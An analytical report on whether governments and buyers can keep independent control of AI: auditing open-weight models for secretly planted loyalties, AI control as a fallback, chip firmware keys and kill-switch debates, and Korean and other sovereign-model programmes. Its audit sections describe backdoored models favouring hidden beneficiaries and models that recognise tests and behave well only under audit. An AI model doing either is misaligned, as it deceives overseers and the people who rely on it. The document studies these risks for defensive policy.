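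An exact match is hard to get, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. If a machine keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice leaves 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Chips that split the work among thousands of processors may add in a different order each time, and the rounding differences grow as training continues. Training a large model twice is also very expensive, so repeating selected segments of the training is more realistic.

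If the two models don't match exactly, the teams can still compare how they behave. If only the original favours a certain company, that is a reason to investigate, but with one pair of runs the difference could be due to chance. If both favour it, the cause is probably in the recipe, but this doesn't show whether anyone put it there on purpose.

Even if the two models matched perfectly, their training data could still be poisoned. Nobody can read 15 trillion tokens the way programmers can read a compiler's source code, and poisoned text would produce the same loyalty in both runs. So would examples that a disloyal model wrote or filtered, if both teams used them. To rule this out, the second team would have to collect its own data, but it would then produce a different model, and the two could no longer be checked for a bit-for-bit match.

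### A short list of suspects

Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty can start with the 25 or so most likely beneficiaries. They can give the model the same request about each of them and about similar people who are not under suspicion, then compare its answers.

The comparison is essential because an untouched model can look loyal too. When auditors in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* knew all the details of the secret loyalty and steered conversations towards it, one small model with no planted loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the tampered model of the same size. In a larger tampered model, replacing the name of the politician it secretly favoured with four others made that politician stand out on three of four measures.

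Even with only 25 names, the search is long, because the auditor also has to guess when the model would act on a loyalty. Testing each name in 40 situations gives 1,000 combinations, and running 20 conversations for each takes 20,000 conversations. If each combination had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a clean model would produce about 50 false alarms. The auditor could repeat those 50 tests with fresh prompts, which would leave two or three, and then repeat these. A government or a large company could afford this, but the 40 situations may not include the right one.

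Holders of the same open-weight file can also share the work of auditing it, because what one of them finds applies to every copy. If ten auditors each had an independent 22% chance of success, the agent's rate on AuditBench's hardest models, at least one would succeed 92% of the time. In practice the auditors would probably use similar tools and miss similar things, which would lower that figure.

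A hidden loyalty, if discovered, would also give investigators more evidence of who planted it than the weak algorithms at Crypto AG did, because the model's behaviour points to the person it favours. But a rival could have planted the loyalty to discredit that person, so investigators would still need records of who had changed the model.

Test awareness weakens all of these advantages. A model that can tell an audit from real work could behave well only during the audit. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily exploit it, but Banerjee and Aarne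 expect biases to become much harder to detect once models can scheme. A ministry could make its audits more realistic by reusing its staff's past requests with only the names changed.

Auditors may also rely on too few developers for their tools. Sheshadri and colleagues' investigating agent was a Claude model from Anthropic. Haselhorst and colleagues used Claude to write and rate their test prompts, and the study of narrow loyalties used Claude to judge conversations and inspect data. There is no sign that this distorted any results. But if auditors everywhere relied on one company's models, whoever controlled those models could influence which loyalties were found, including any in the company's own products. Even models without hidden loyalties can be biased judges, since Goel and colleagues found that models rate similar models too highly. An auditor should therefore use models from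 several developers, none of them related to the model being audited, and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

A buyer who still can't be sure of a model can limit what it can do. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control. The buyer assumes the model may be compromised, monitors its work, and blocks harmful actions as they happen. A ministry might let such a model draft payments but not send them. This protects the ministry even if no one finds out whom the model serves, but the ministry gives up some of the speed and independence it bought the model for.

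## Do chips and firmware give their makers a hold over every holder?

A ministry that monitors a suspect model and blocks its payments still runs both the model and the monitor on chips that someone else made. Another ministry with an unrelated model may use the same chips, and comparing the two models' weights would not reveal this shared dependence. Chip makers and cloud companies can already refuse to supply or serve a holder. The evidence that they could secretly take over a holder's models is much weaker.

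### What lies under a model

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used GPUs, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them with machines from toolmakers such as ASML of the Netherlands. Each chip has *firmware*, built-in software that starts the chip and manages its basic functions. The server's operating system uses the chip through another program, called a driver. Many data centres belong to cloud companies, which rent computing power to holders who don't own chips.

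The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs at more than half. A share that large puts the effective number of suppliers below four, however many small rivals there are. The figure covers only GPUs, so it leaves out the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom.

Manufacturing is more concentrated than design, because TSMC also makes the leading chips of Google and of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. A buyer who chose all three brands would have three sets of firmware but would still depend on one manufacturer. An earthquake or a war in Taiwan could stop new supplies of all three, though chips already in use would keep working.

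Software also ties customers to Nvidia. Programs written for its GPUs with its CUDA software need adapting before they will run on other chips. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the French competition authority has expressed concern about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA.

### Who decides what a chip will run

Chip makers sign firmware much as developers sign model files, except that the chip does the checking:

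1. The maker keeps a private key and builds the matching public key into the chip, where nobody can change it.
2. The maker signs each new version of the firmware with the private key.
3. When the chip starts, a small permanent program checks the signature on the firmware.
4. If the signature is valid, the chip runs the firmware. Otherwise it refuses.

This stops a criminal from installing altered firmware, but it also stops the owner from replacing the maker's firmware with their own, because the chip accepts only versions signed with the private key. A thief who stole the key could also get firmware accepted, and so could a government with the power to order the maker to sign it. An intruder could replace the constant in Juniper's software, but couldn't replace a key permanently built into a chip. A signed update still has to reach the chip, though, and the data centre's owner normally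 decides when to install it.

*Remote attestation* lets someone elsewhere check what a chip is running. In May 2026, Nvidia explained how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its service for monitoring GPUs in data centres. A program on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU, signed using certificates that trace back to Nvidia, and sends them to Nvidia's verification service. The service compares them with the values Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs every day, or whenever the customer asks.

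Passing attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and that nobody has altered Nvidia's firmware. It can't show that the firmware is harmless, because Nvidia supplied the certificates, the firmware and the values the firmware is checked against. Intel offers an attestation service that covers some Nvidia GPUs (Intel, 2026), but their identity still depends on Nvidia's certificates.

### Five powers that hardware could give

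| Power | What it would take | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Locating a chip | Software on the server and a timed reply | Documented |
| Refusing new chips, repairs or updates | A decision by the supplier | Documented for new chips |
| Slowing or disabling a chip | Special firmware or a feature built into the chip | Proposed; Nvidia denies having it |
| Reading a holder's data | Firmware or a driver that copies data out | Speculative for chip makers |
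| Steering a model's answers | Precise changes to a model's weights or calculations | Speculative |

**Locating a chip.** Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses "landmark servers" in known places. A server sends a signal to a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after $t$ milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back, so the chip's distance $d$ in kilometres satisfies

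$$d\le 100\,t.$$

If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed up the signal. A slow reply is ambiguous, since the chip may have a bad connection. The method also works poorly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so even a reply to a server there within 2 milliseconds wouldn't show which side of the border a chip was on.

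**Refusing supplies.** A supplier needs no special technology to withhold chips or updates. In late 2026 Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Refusal works slowly against a holder who already has chips. Without updates, the chips would keep running but would miss security fixes and might not support newer software.

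The power to disable chips would be the most dangerous for diffused control, because someone who could switch off everyone else's chips wouldn't need loyal models. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling* quotes a statement Nvidia gave Reuters that no feature in its GPUs lets the company or any remote actor disable them. That describes today's chips, and Nvidia could presumably write and sign firmware that stopped a GPU, though it would have to get owners to install it. A future chip could also require a new signed licence every month, and its maker could then disable it by withholding the licence. Holders would notice a shutdown at once, unlike a hidden loyalty, but they couldn't replace thousands of chips as quickly as they could switch models.

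Fleet Intelligence collects data about the machines, such as temperature, power use and errors. This might reveal when a customer starts a large training run, but it does not include the customer's documents. Nvidia has published the source code of the program that collects the data, so customers can check what it collects. Malicious firmware might be able to copy what a chip processes, but it would have to send the copies out over a network that the holder can monitor. A cloud company is better placed than a chip maker to read a customer's data, because it runs the servers. Confidential computing reduces this risk by encrypting the data so the cloud company can't read it, but the customer then has to trust the chip maker instead.

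Steering a model's answers would be much harder. A chip multiplies large tables of numbers and has no record of which numbers make a model favour one bidder over another. Malicious firmware would have to identify a particular model and change the right numbers. Shared origins could make this easier, because an attacker could work out the changes in advance if thousands of holders ran the same open-weight file. Fine-tuned copies would be less predictable. Anyone with that much skill and access would probably find it easier to tamper with the model's training.

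### The H20 dispute

In May 2025 American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make chip companies track exported AI chips. According to a press report in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the bill also left room to require remote kill switches later. In July the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location checks.

At the end of that month, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. A press report reposted by aggregoctt quotes the regulator as saying American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips have location tracking and can be shut down remotely. In the quoted statement, the regulator cited those experts rather than a test of the chip. It may have mistaken American proposals for existing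 features, or had its own reasons to discourage Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

In August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., denied the accusation in the company's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He also opposed the American proposals, arguing that a built-in kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping a way in for the government. Researchers soon found fundamental flaws in it. Reber compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake, and contrasted it with optional software that the user controls.

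When Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025, it called it an opt-in service. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could simply decline to use it. But in November 2026, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026), Nvidia made the software a condition for new official cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require the software of all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States.

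The software still can't disable a GPU. It covers just over 100,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's own cloud has hundreds of thousands. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia hasn't given a deadline for the new requirement or said exactly how it will verify locations in audits. The service also attests only Nvidia's two newest generations of GPU, so it can't cryptographically verify the older H100, which has featured in many smuggling cases.

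### What Congress has agreed

In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, but reports disagree about what the bill required. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says the bill did not force companies to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, and let existing security practices count toward compliance. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* says the bill mandated location checks, relying on a release from a congressional committee that supports it.

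By early December, House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach a version of the bill to the annual defence legislation, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Eastland doesn't mention a remote shutdown requirement.

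The same package includes two other bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted tools that Chinese factories already own. Factories depend on their toolmakers for maintenance, so the United States could use this requirement to pressure factories abroad without hiding any feature in the machines.

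The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had helped word the three bills but had not endorsed them. In January, White House adviser David Sacks had publicly opposed a similar bill on export licences, which a House committee passed 42 to 2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

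### The case for tracking chips, and the case against

Advocates of location checks argue that export rules do little if nobody can tell where chips end up. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. Exame describes an American prosecution in which an intermediary allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. About $510 million of equipment allegedly went to China within a few weeks, and the alleged smugglers are accused of using replica servers to fool inspectors. If that is true, a cryptographic identity check would have been more useful than a visit, because a replica can't produce a genuine chip's signature. Location checks could also help states verify a future treaty on AI by showing where each side's declared chips were.

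The critics' objection is strongest against remote shutdown. If one company or government could disable most of the world's AI chips, anyone who took over the shutdown system could too. Misuse of location data would do less immediate harm, though it would help a state planning sabotage to find its enemy's data centres. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing strict controls, because they limit where it can sell, but an intruder could misuse a kill switch whatever Nvidia's motives.

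A maker of widely used hardware is also an obvious target for intelligence services. In November 2026 Nvidia's board began investigating whether Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who resigned and returned 11 days later. China calls the espionage allegations unfounded. The allegations concern information about chips and their diversion to China, not the keys that sign Nvidia's firmware.

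Some enforcement requires no new chip features. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected when their information exposes illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would create no new point of attack, but it relies on someone knowing about the smuggling and being willing to report it.

### Safeguards against the keyholder

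One safeguard is to share the power to sign firmware. Suppose five organisations each hold a key, and a chip accepts new firmware only if at least three of them sign it. If each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker controls three or more is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.05)^k(0.95)^{5-k}\approx 0.0012,$$

or 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single keyholder. Requiring all five signatures would make an attack far less likely still, but any one organisation could then block an urgent security fix. If each had a 5% chance of being unable or unwilling to sign, fixes would fail 23% of the time. The benefit also depends on independence. If all five were American companies, one government might be able to give orders to all of them.

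Publishing a chip's design and its firmware's source code would let outsiders look for hidden functions. They could also compile the firmware themselves and check that the result matches the file the maker signed. Nobody can check a manufactured chip this way, and confirming that its billions of tiny components match the published design is extremely difficult.

Another option is to limit what a tracking system can do. It could be designed to prove a chip's identity but not to stop the chip from working. Nvidia's software is limited in this way, since it only reads data. But if the limit is set in firmware, the keyholder can remove it by signing a new version. Building the limit permanently into the hardware would prevent that, though any mistake in that part of the chip could then never be corrected.

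### Rented chips

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, because a company in China can rent computing power in Malaysia without importing anything. American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 address this by restricting remote access. Eastland describes them as a first step towards stopping Chinese companies from using chip clusters that could train advanced models. Nvidia says it is applying the rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

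The rules show how a government could control holders through their cloud companies. If a holder runs its own copy of an open-weight model on rented chips, the cloud company can cut the holder off immediately. The holder could move the file to another cloud, which would protect it from a dispute with the first company, but not from a government whose rules bind both companies or from a fault in the chips that both use.

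Chip makers have influence over cloud companies too. Kirkwood reports that Nvidia has acknowledged allocating chips to the customers it thinks will use them soonest. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, official partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, which is why Nvidia could make its location software a condition of partnership.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

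On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.93 billion. Nvidia already designs the chips that most open-weight models run on, and the purchase would give it the main site for distributing those models. It also publishes its own models and says it is the largest contributor of open models and data to the site.

Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to host models from every developer and support every company's chips, and that users would not need Nvidia's hardware. Critics quoted by The Indian Express replied that Nvidia could keep these promises and still make the site's models run fastest on its own chips.

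Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. In October, US Justice Department officials were asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture "a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such questions don't necessarily lead to a lawsuit. When Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia in November, developers worried that his successor might not share his enthusiasm for open models. *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI* (Pragya, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the company's commitment to them would not change.

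The site's owner could affect shared model origins by deciding which models people find first, and so which ones they build on. A dishonest owner could also replace a model file with an altered copy, though users who checked the developer's signature would detect this if they got the public key from somewhere else. The owner could more easily tamper with the site's record of which models descend from which, because publishers' tags usually aren't signed.

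Governments may also pressure Hugging Face. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* quotes Nvidia's warning to investors that "government restrictions may negatively impact our business and the Hugging Face platform".

### Other chips

AMD and Google are Nvidia's strongest competitors, and AMD has made billion-dollar deals with several AI developers. A holder who used both AMD's and Nvidia's chips would be protected against the theft of one company's signing key. But AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom are all American, so they are subject to the same export rules. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, says in Știrile ProTV's *Europa nu are alternative la Nvidia* that the United States dominates chip design almost completely and that Europe has no alternative.

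China has the best prospect of building a separate supply of chips because it has its own designers, notably Huawei, and its own factories. Its main difficulty is manufacturing. Export controls already keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and the Match Act would make it harder for China to buy or maintain others. But China still accounts for about 20% of ASML's expected revenue this year, so its factories are buying a lot of equipment.

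American controls also help Huawei by removing its strongest competitor. Nvidia has stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it could license for China, and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October. If Chinese companies switch to domestic chips, there will be two largely separate groups of chip makers, and no single key or government order could stop the chips from both.

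That would do little to help a Chinese hospital or a Malaysian cloud company that could buy from only one group. A country that could buy from both might run its essential services on one group's chips and keep a reserve of the other's. It would have to pay for two sets of equipment, adapt its software to each, and trust that neither government would stop selling to a customer who bought from the other.

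## Do national programmes and multiple vendors restore independence?

A government that can't verify whom a model serves can still avoid depending on one maker by funding a model built at home or buying from several companies. Either policy can add models with separate origins, but a home-built model may contain imported parts, and competing companies may share a weakness.

### What a country can build for itself

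Governments call AI *sovereign* when their own country controls it. Few countries control every layer of a system.

| Layer | What a country can do itself | What may still come from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Collect and check the training text | Text that foreign models wrote |
| Base model | Train from random weights | The model's design and the chips |
| Fine-tuning | Adapt a foreign model to its language and laws | Whatever the foreign developer left in the weights |
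| Hosting | Run the model on domestic computers | The model itself |
| Chips | Design and manufacture its own | Chipmaking machines |

Hosting a model locally, fine-tuning it and building a new base model protect against different things. *Upstage's Solar Pro 4 becomes available to civil servants on gov't network* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Korean civil servants can now use the model inside the government's closed network and that internal data stays there. A foreign model on the same computers would also keep the data there, but it would still contain any backdoor it came with. To get a model with a separate origin, a country needs a new base model. Fine-tuning a foreign model is cheap and makes it more useful locally, but it is the weakest protection against a planted loyalty because so much of the original model survives.

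A simpler reason to build a national model is that the country keeps it whatever happens abroad. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) point out in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that the American government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5, and that developers of open models can tighten their licences or stop publishing.

### The Korean contest

South Korea, which Kan and colleagues consider the leader in sovereign AI, chose its national models through a knockout contest. In August 2025 the science ministry picked five of 15 applicants, consortia led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and Upstage. According to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025), they were to share 200 billion won (roughly $145 million) in support. Kan and colleagues put the budget for the whole contest at about $350 million.

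The target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Every six months the ministry would drop one team, until two remained. It lent chips to the teams that needed them and bought data for every team, including records from the National Archives and the patent office.

The ministry required each team to build its model "from scratch". According to the Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026), this meant training the whole model from newly initialised weights, using the team's own architecture, data and training process. Teams could use open-source tools, provided no outside licence limited Korea's control of the result. Kan and colleagues say the ministry settled the details only after the teams had submitted their models, when it decided to tolerate foreign architectures but not foreign weights.

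That decision eliminated Naver in the first evaluation, in January 2026. LG came top with 90.2 points out of 100 and NC AI came last. Naver had scored well enough to advance, but it had used encoders from Alibaba's Qwen family. An encoder converts pictures or sound into numbers that a language model can process. *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model* (Lee, 2026) reports an analysis that found a 99.51% similarity between the two companies' vision encoders. Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder and said it could switch to its own at any time.

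Researchers quoted in The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* objected that borrowing encoders is standard practice and that few companies can afford to train every part themselves. Some suspected that an American encoder would have attracted less scrutiny. Cho Kyung-hyun of New York University called the decision "regrettable" and argued that AI's strength lies in combining parts from many sources. Lee Kyoung-jun of Kyung Hee University thought the key question was whether legal or proprietary limits could restrict independent use.

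Naver had a good case by Lee's test, because the encoders were free to use. The ministry's rule makes more sense as a precaution against hidden faults. A backdoor that someone outside Naver put in a vision encoder could make the whole system misread a certain sign or face. The danger is narrower than with a borrowed language model, because the encoder doesn't decide what the system does with a picture. The rule is also stricter about weights than about training text. Upstage passed even though more than a fifth of the training tokens for the first Solar Open were synthetic.

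The ministry now had one team fewer than planned, so it invited new entrants. Naver, NC AI and Kakao all declined. The Financial News' *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (2026) describes a widespread view in the industry that the harm from a second public failure would outweigh the value of the prize. The place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees.

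### The best score comes last

All four teams released their next models in July. The sizes and licence terms in the table are from *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026). The scores are from *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) and use the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Index score | Commercial use |
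|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 314 billion | 47 | Only with written permission |
| Upstage's Solar Open 2 | 250 billion | 37 | Allowed, with conditions on naming |
| SK Telecom's A.X K2 | 688 billion | 35 | Allowed |
| LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion | 31 | Allowed |

Motif's model ranked tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. On 18 August the ministry eliminated it.

Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25. Only 4 points separated the best and worst teams on benchmarks, so Motif's large lead on the index gained it very few points. The gaps on the other two parts were 2.4 and 5 points, and Kan and colleagues say Motif came last on both. The ministry said Motif was weaker on usability. Its restrictive licence may also have hurt it, since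 the reviewers were judging each model's benefit to Korean industry.

Kan and colleagues think the result was a serious mistake. Users knew whose model they were testing, and the experts scored vague qualities such as "future plans". Kan and colleagues also heard that reviewers feared foreign investors might take Motif's technology abroad, which is an odd worry because the contest requires entrants to publish their models. Motif filed a formal objection, but the same three teams were still the only ones left in October.

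Those three are now in the final evaluation, and the ministry expects to choose two winners in February 2027. The prize may matter less by then. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government plans to start a separate programme in March 2027 to build a frontier model, with a budget of 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), ten times the contest's. Officials acknowledge that foreign progress has changed the competitive landscape since they set the 95% target, but the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, insists both programmes will continue because industry doesn't always need the largest model.

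Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to switch to the frontier model if it succeeds. Korea would then have spent two years creating several domestic model origins, and its users would be concentrated on one of them.

### Cheap to build, hard to keep level

The most encouraging figure from the Korean contest is the cost of computing for Motif 3, which Kan and colleagues estimate at about $15 million, including failed experiments. Nearly every government could afford that, so the number of separately trained base models could grow a good deal.

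Whether those models would be good enough depends on the task. In Upstage's own tests (*Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026), its model averaged 85.4 on Korean benchmarks, against 84.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Judges who didn't know which model was which preferred Upstage's answer on 44.1% of 835 conversation turns and DeepSeek's on 26.6%. LG claims that its newer K-EXAONE 2.5 is roughly level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. 이 (2026) points out in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* that LG did the measuring and that Flash is DeepSeek's light model.

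Independent scores look much worse. On 2 December 2026, according to IT之家's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*, Solar Pro 4 scored 14 on the latest version of the Artificial Analysis index, A.X K2 scored 9 and K-EXAONE scored 8. Motif wasn't listed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 66. Artificial Analysis had changed the index since August, so these scores don't mean the Korean models had become worse. But a gap of more than 50 points is hard to reconcile with a target of 95%.

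A weaker model is a loss for diffused control, whose defenders assume that holders have roughly equal capabilities. A ministry can draft letters with a model that is a year behind, but it would struggle to defend its networks with one.

### Switzerland, India and the Emirates

Other countries have built less and borrowed more, though some have since replaced what they borrowed.

| Programme | Base model | Parameters | Chips |
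|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, second round | Domestic | 250 to 750 billion | Mostly Nvidia |
| Switzerland, Apertus | Domestic | 8 and 70 billion | Nvidia |
| India, Sarvam | French at first, then domestic | 24 billion, then 30 and 105 billion | Nvidia |
| United Arab Emirates, K2 Think | Chinese at first, then domestic | 32 billion, then 70 billion | American, from Cerebras, to run it |

Swiss developers trained Apertus on a computer that the country already owned for scientific research. They reported that the larger version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on general language tests. Apertus's public training data may matter more to a Swiss hospital than a higher score would.

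In 2024 India's government approved 10,372 crore rupees, about $1.25 billion, for its national AI mission, most of it for things other than language models. It then chose a start-up, Sarvam AI, to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. Sarvam's first large release, in May 2025, was a fine-tuned version of a model from France's Mistral. An Indian ministry that used it would have had an Indian supplier and a model adapted to Indian languages, but the underlying model would still have been French. In February 2026 Sarvam released two models trained from scratch.

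In the Emirates, a state-backed university and the company G42 presented K2 Think in September 2025 as a national achievement in reasoning. They had built it by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, so counting it as a third option alongside American and Chinese models would have meant counting Alibaba twice. Its successor uses a base model that the university trained itself. An earlier Emirati model, Falcon 180B, also had domestically trained weights but relied on a foreign company for computing instead, because its makers trained it on Amazon's cloud.

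The Indian and Emirati programmes both started with a foreign base model and replaced it within about a year. A programme's independence can therefore change from one release to the next, so buyers need to know which release they have.

None of the four programmes is independent in hardware. Korea has come closest to trying. 민 (2026) reports in *‘국가대표 AI’ 새달 2차 평가… 승부처는 에이전트 능력·운영 효율* that in July the chip company Rebellions, a partner of SK Telecom, ran the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 on a single server with its own chips. But the government's support for the remaining teams consists of about 1,000 Nvidia B200s, and NAVER (2026) uses the term "sovereign AI factory" for a data centre it is expanding on Nvidia's platform.

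National developers have also begun to pool their work. NAVER Cloud (2026) announced in June that it was joining Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, whose members, including Mistral and Sarvam, share research, expertise, data and computing power to build open models. Sharing should help small developers keep up, but it could also give Korean, French and Indian models some of the same training data, so that one poisoned batch reached all three. The risk depends largely on which data the members share.

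### The Pentagon's four suppliers

A government that doesn't want to build its own models can buy from several developers. In July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In theory this was a good arrangement, because all four train their own base models.

In practice the four weren't interchangeable. By early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only leading model in use on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

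Trump's order gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. The deadline doesn't show how long the work took, and the size of the contracts doesn't show what it cost to adapt software and retrain staff. But the Pentagon still expected to need months to replace the supplier it relied on most, even with three others already under contract. If it had discovered a hidden loyalty in Claude, it would have had to either use a disloyal model for part of that time or do without it.

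OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work within hours of the order. It said its contract reflected similar limits on surveillance and weapons. The speed of the agreement shows that having several suppliers, which helps protect a buyer against a disloyal one, also makes it easier to replace one that refuses on principle. If a government wanted help with something unlawful, it could keep asking until a supplier agreed.

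Putting every model behind a common interface makes switching faster, because staff and software don't have to adapt when the model changes. Korea's government platform offers Solar Pro 4 through Samsung SDS's FabriX, which could play this role. But every agency then depends on the interface, and whoever controls it can read or alter what passes through.

### How much does a second vendor help?

Suppose each vendor's model has a 5% chance of compromise, and a tenth of that risk comes from something all the vendors share, such as a data supplier. Let $q$ be the chance that one model is compromised, $b$ the shared fraction of that risk, and $n$ the number of vendors. The chance that every model is compromised is

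$$P=bq+\bigl((1-b)q\bigr)^n.$$

The first term covers the shared cause, which affects all the vendors together, so adding vendors doesn't reduce it. The second covers causes particular to each vendor, and the chance is raised to the power $n$ because all $n$ of them have to occur. The formula ignores the tiny chance that both kinds of cause occur at once. Reliability engineers use the same calculation for backup pumps and generators and call $b$ the beta factor.

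With these numbers $bq$ is 0.5% and $(1-b)q$ is 4.5%.

| Vendors | Every model compromised | At least one compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.70% | about 9% |
| 3 | 0.51% | about 13% |
| 10 | 0.50% | about 37% |

Adding a second vendor removes most of the risk that the buyer has no honest model, and a third removes little more. The risk never falls below 0.50%, however many vendors the buyer adds. If the vendors' risks were fully independent, three vendors would reduce it to 0.0125%, about forty times lower.

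The values of $q$ and $b$ are assumptions. Nobody has measured $q$, and $b$ might be far from a tenth. If half the risk were shared, two vendors would leave a 2.6% chance that both were compromised, and adding more vendors could never bring it below 2.5%. Whatever the values, a buyer can lower the floor $bq$ only by reducing the shared risk. If the shared fraction fell from a tenth to a twentieth, two vendors would leave a 0.48% chance, which is lower than any number of vendors could reach when the fraction was a tenth.

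The entrants in the Korean contest trained separate weights, but the ministry gave them some of the same data, and one government set the rules for all of them. A buyer who used both LG's model and SK Telecom's would be well protected against a dishonest engineer at either company, much less protected against someone who had tampered with the shared data, and least protected against the government itself.

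### More doors to guard

The last column of the table gets worse with every vendor. Which column matters depends on how the buyer uses the models. If three models check each other's work, an attacker has to compromise all three to get a false answer through. If the ministry gives contracts to one model, personnel files to another and software to the third, a single compromised model can do damage in its own area, for example by leaking documents to an intelligence service. Using three vendors raises the chance that at least one model is compromised from 5% to about 13%.

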